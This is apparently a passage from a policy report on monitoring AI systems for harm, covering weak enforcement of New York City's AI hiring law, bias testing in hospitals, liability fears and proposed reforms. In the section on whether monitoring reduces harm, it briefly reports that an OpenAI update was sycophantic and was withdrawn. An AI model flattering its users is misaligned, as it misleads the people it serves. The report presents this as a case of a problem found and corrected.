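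New York City has done little to enforce its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review that called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

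Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts a year can bring more than $500,000 in fines. Fines of that size should deter employers, but only if they expect the city to find the violation. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities. Enforcement may already be stricter than it was during the review.

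Governments are also slow to control their own AI systems. McDonough (2026) reports in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* that New York City had only partly carried out the comptroller's 2023 recommendations on its use of AI. According to Government Technology, a separate audit of New York State's agencies found too little central guidance and oversight.

### Whether monitoring reduces harm

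None of these studies measured whether people fare better where organisations monitor their systems. There is little direct evidence on this, and the case for monitoring rests mostly on individual cases where a problem was found and corrected. OpenAI noticed within days that its update was sycophantic and withdrew it. The maker of the US hospital algorithm greatly reduced its bias by changing what the algorithm predicted, though outside researchers had found the problem. A health system's software double-booked appointments for patients who seemed likely to miss them, so if both patients came, each had less time with a clinician. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that the health system instead offered those patients flexible times, video appointments, and help with transport or childcare.

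These cases show that organisations can correct a harm once they know about it. They are poor evidence of how often monitoring leads to a correction, because a company is less likely to publicise a gap that it found and ignored.

The study of Veterans Affairs hospitals by Davis and colleagues comes closer to a controlled comparison. Updates triggered by its automatic detector had no consistent effect on disparities. Because the detector used pooled data, this is evidence against relying on overall performance but not against monitoring each group.

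Comparing the number of problems reported at monitored and unmonitored sites would be misleading, because organisations that look for harm find more of it. Suppose 20 hospitals each use a system with a harmful gap. Ten monitor the system, of which eight find the gap and six correct it. Of the other ten, one finds and corrects it. The hospitals that monitor report eight problems and the others report one, yet the gap remains at four of the hospitals that monitor and nine of those that don't.

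A fair test would introduce monitoring at randomly chosen hospitals first and at the rest a year later. Researchers would use the same method at every hospital to measure missed diagnoses in each patient group. Until someone runs such a trial, the size of the benefit will remain unknown. This uncertainty doesn't justify delaying monitoring, because an organisation that doesn't measure a gap can correct it only by luck or after someone else finds it.

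### Why practice is weak

Cost explains part of the problem, especially in hospitals. The University of Minnesota reports that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to test their models. Makers could bear more of this cost. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance says makers should have a plan for monitoring performance after release. Each hospital would then not have to design its own system, though the maker would still need data on local patients. But cost doesn't explain well why audits from Fortune 500 companies are lacking, since these companies can afford one a year.

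Fear of liability may matter more to large companies, because measuring a gap between groups creates evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. The law firm DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the lawyers' advice confidential. This can help an employer correct a fault, but it also hides the fault from applicants and regulators. Few organisations would admit that they avoid measuring bias for fear of liability, so it is hard to know how many do. Regulators could reduce penalties for companies that find a gap, disclose it and correct it promptly, and could treat failure to measure as a violation. The reduction should depend on the correction, because otherwise a company could qualify for it with a worthless audit.

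It is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring. In the hospital survey, 74% said more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check financial models. Sharing responsibility can work well if each body has a different job, but hospitals varied in how many bodies they named and which ones. The simplest remedy is to make the person who can stop a system also responsible for checking its results for every group.

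Missing data on race and sex limit even organisations that want to monitor, and collecting those data raises the privacy problems described earlier. Other gaps are easier to fill. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit each audit to a public archive, keep old audits available, and record the tool's version and the dates of the data. They also want auditors to check more groups, since Local Law 144 doesn't cover disability or age. Most of these changes would cost employers little and let outsiders compare a tool's results from year to year.

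Better data and clearer roles will achieve little if organisations lose nothing by failing to monitor. The evidence from New York suggests that a duty is weak when companies decide whether it applies to them and the regulator rarely checks. Lee and colleagues propose a stronger incentive for medical devices. Some clearances would expire unless the maker supplied confirmatory data, even if nobody had complained. This could remove useful devices made by small companies, so the FDA would need to match the evidence it demands to the risk. It would also need to require results by group. Otherwise, a maker could renew its clearance with good average performance even if the device had got worse for a minority of patients.
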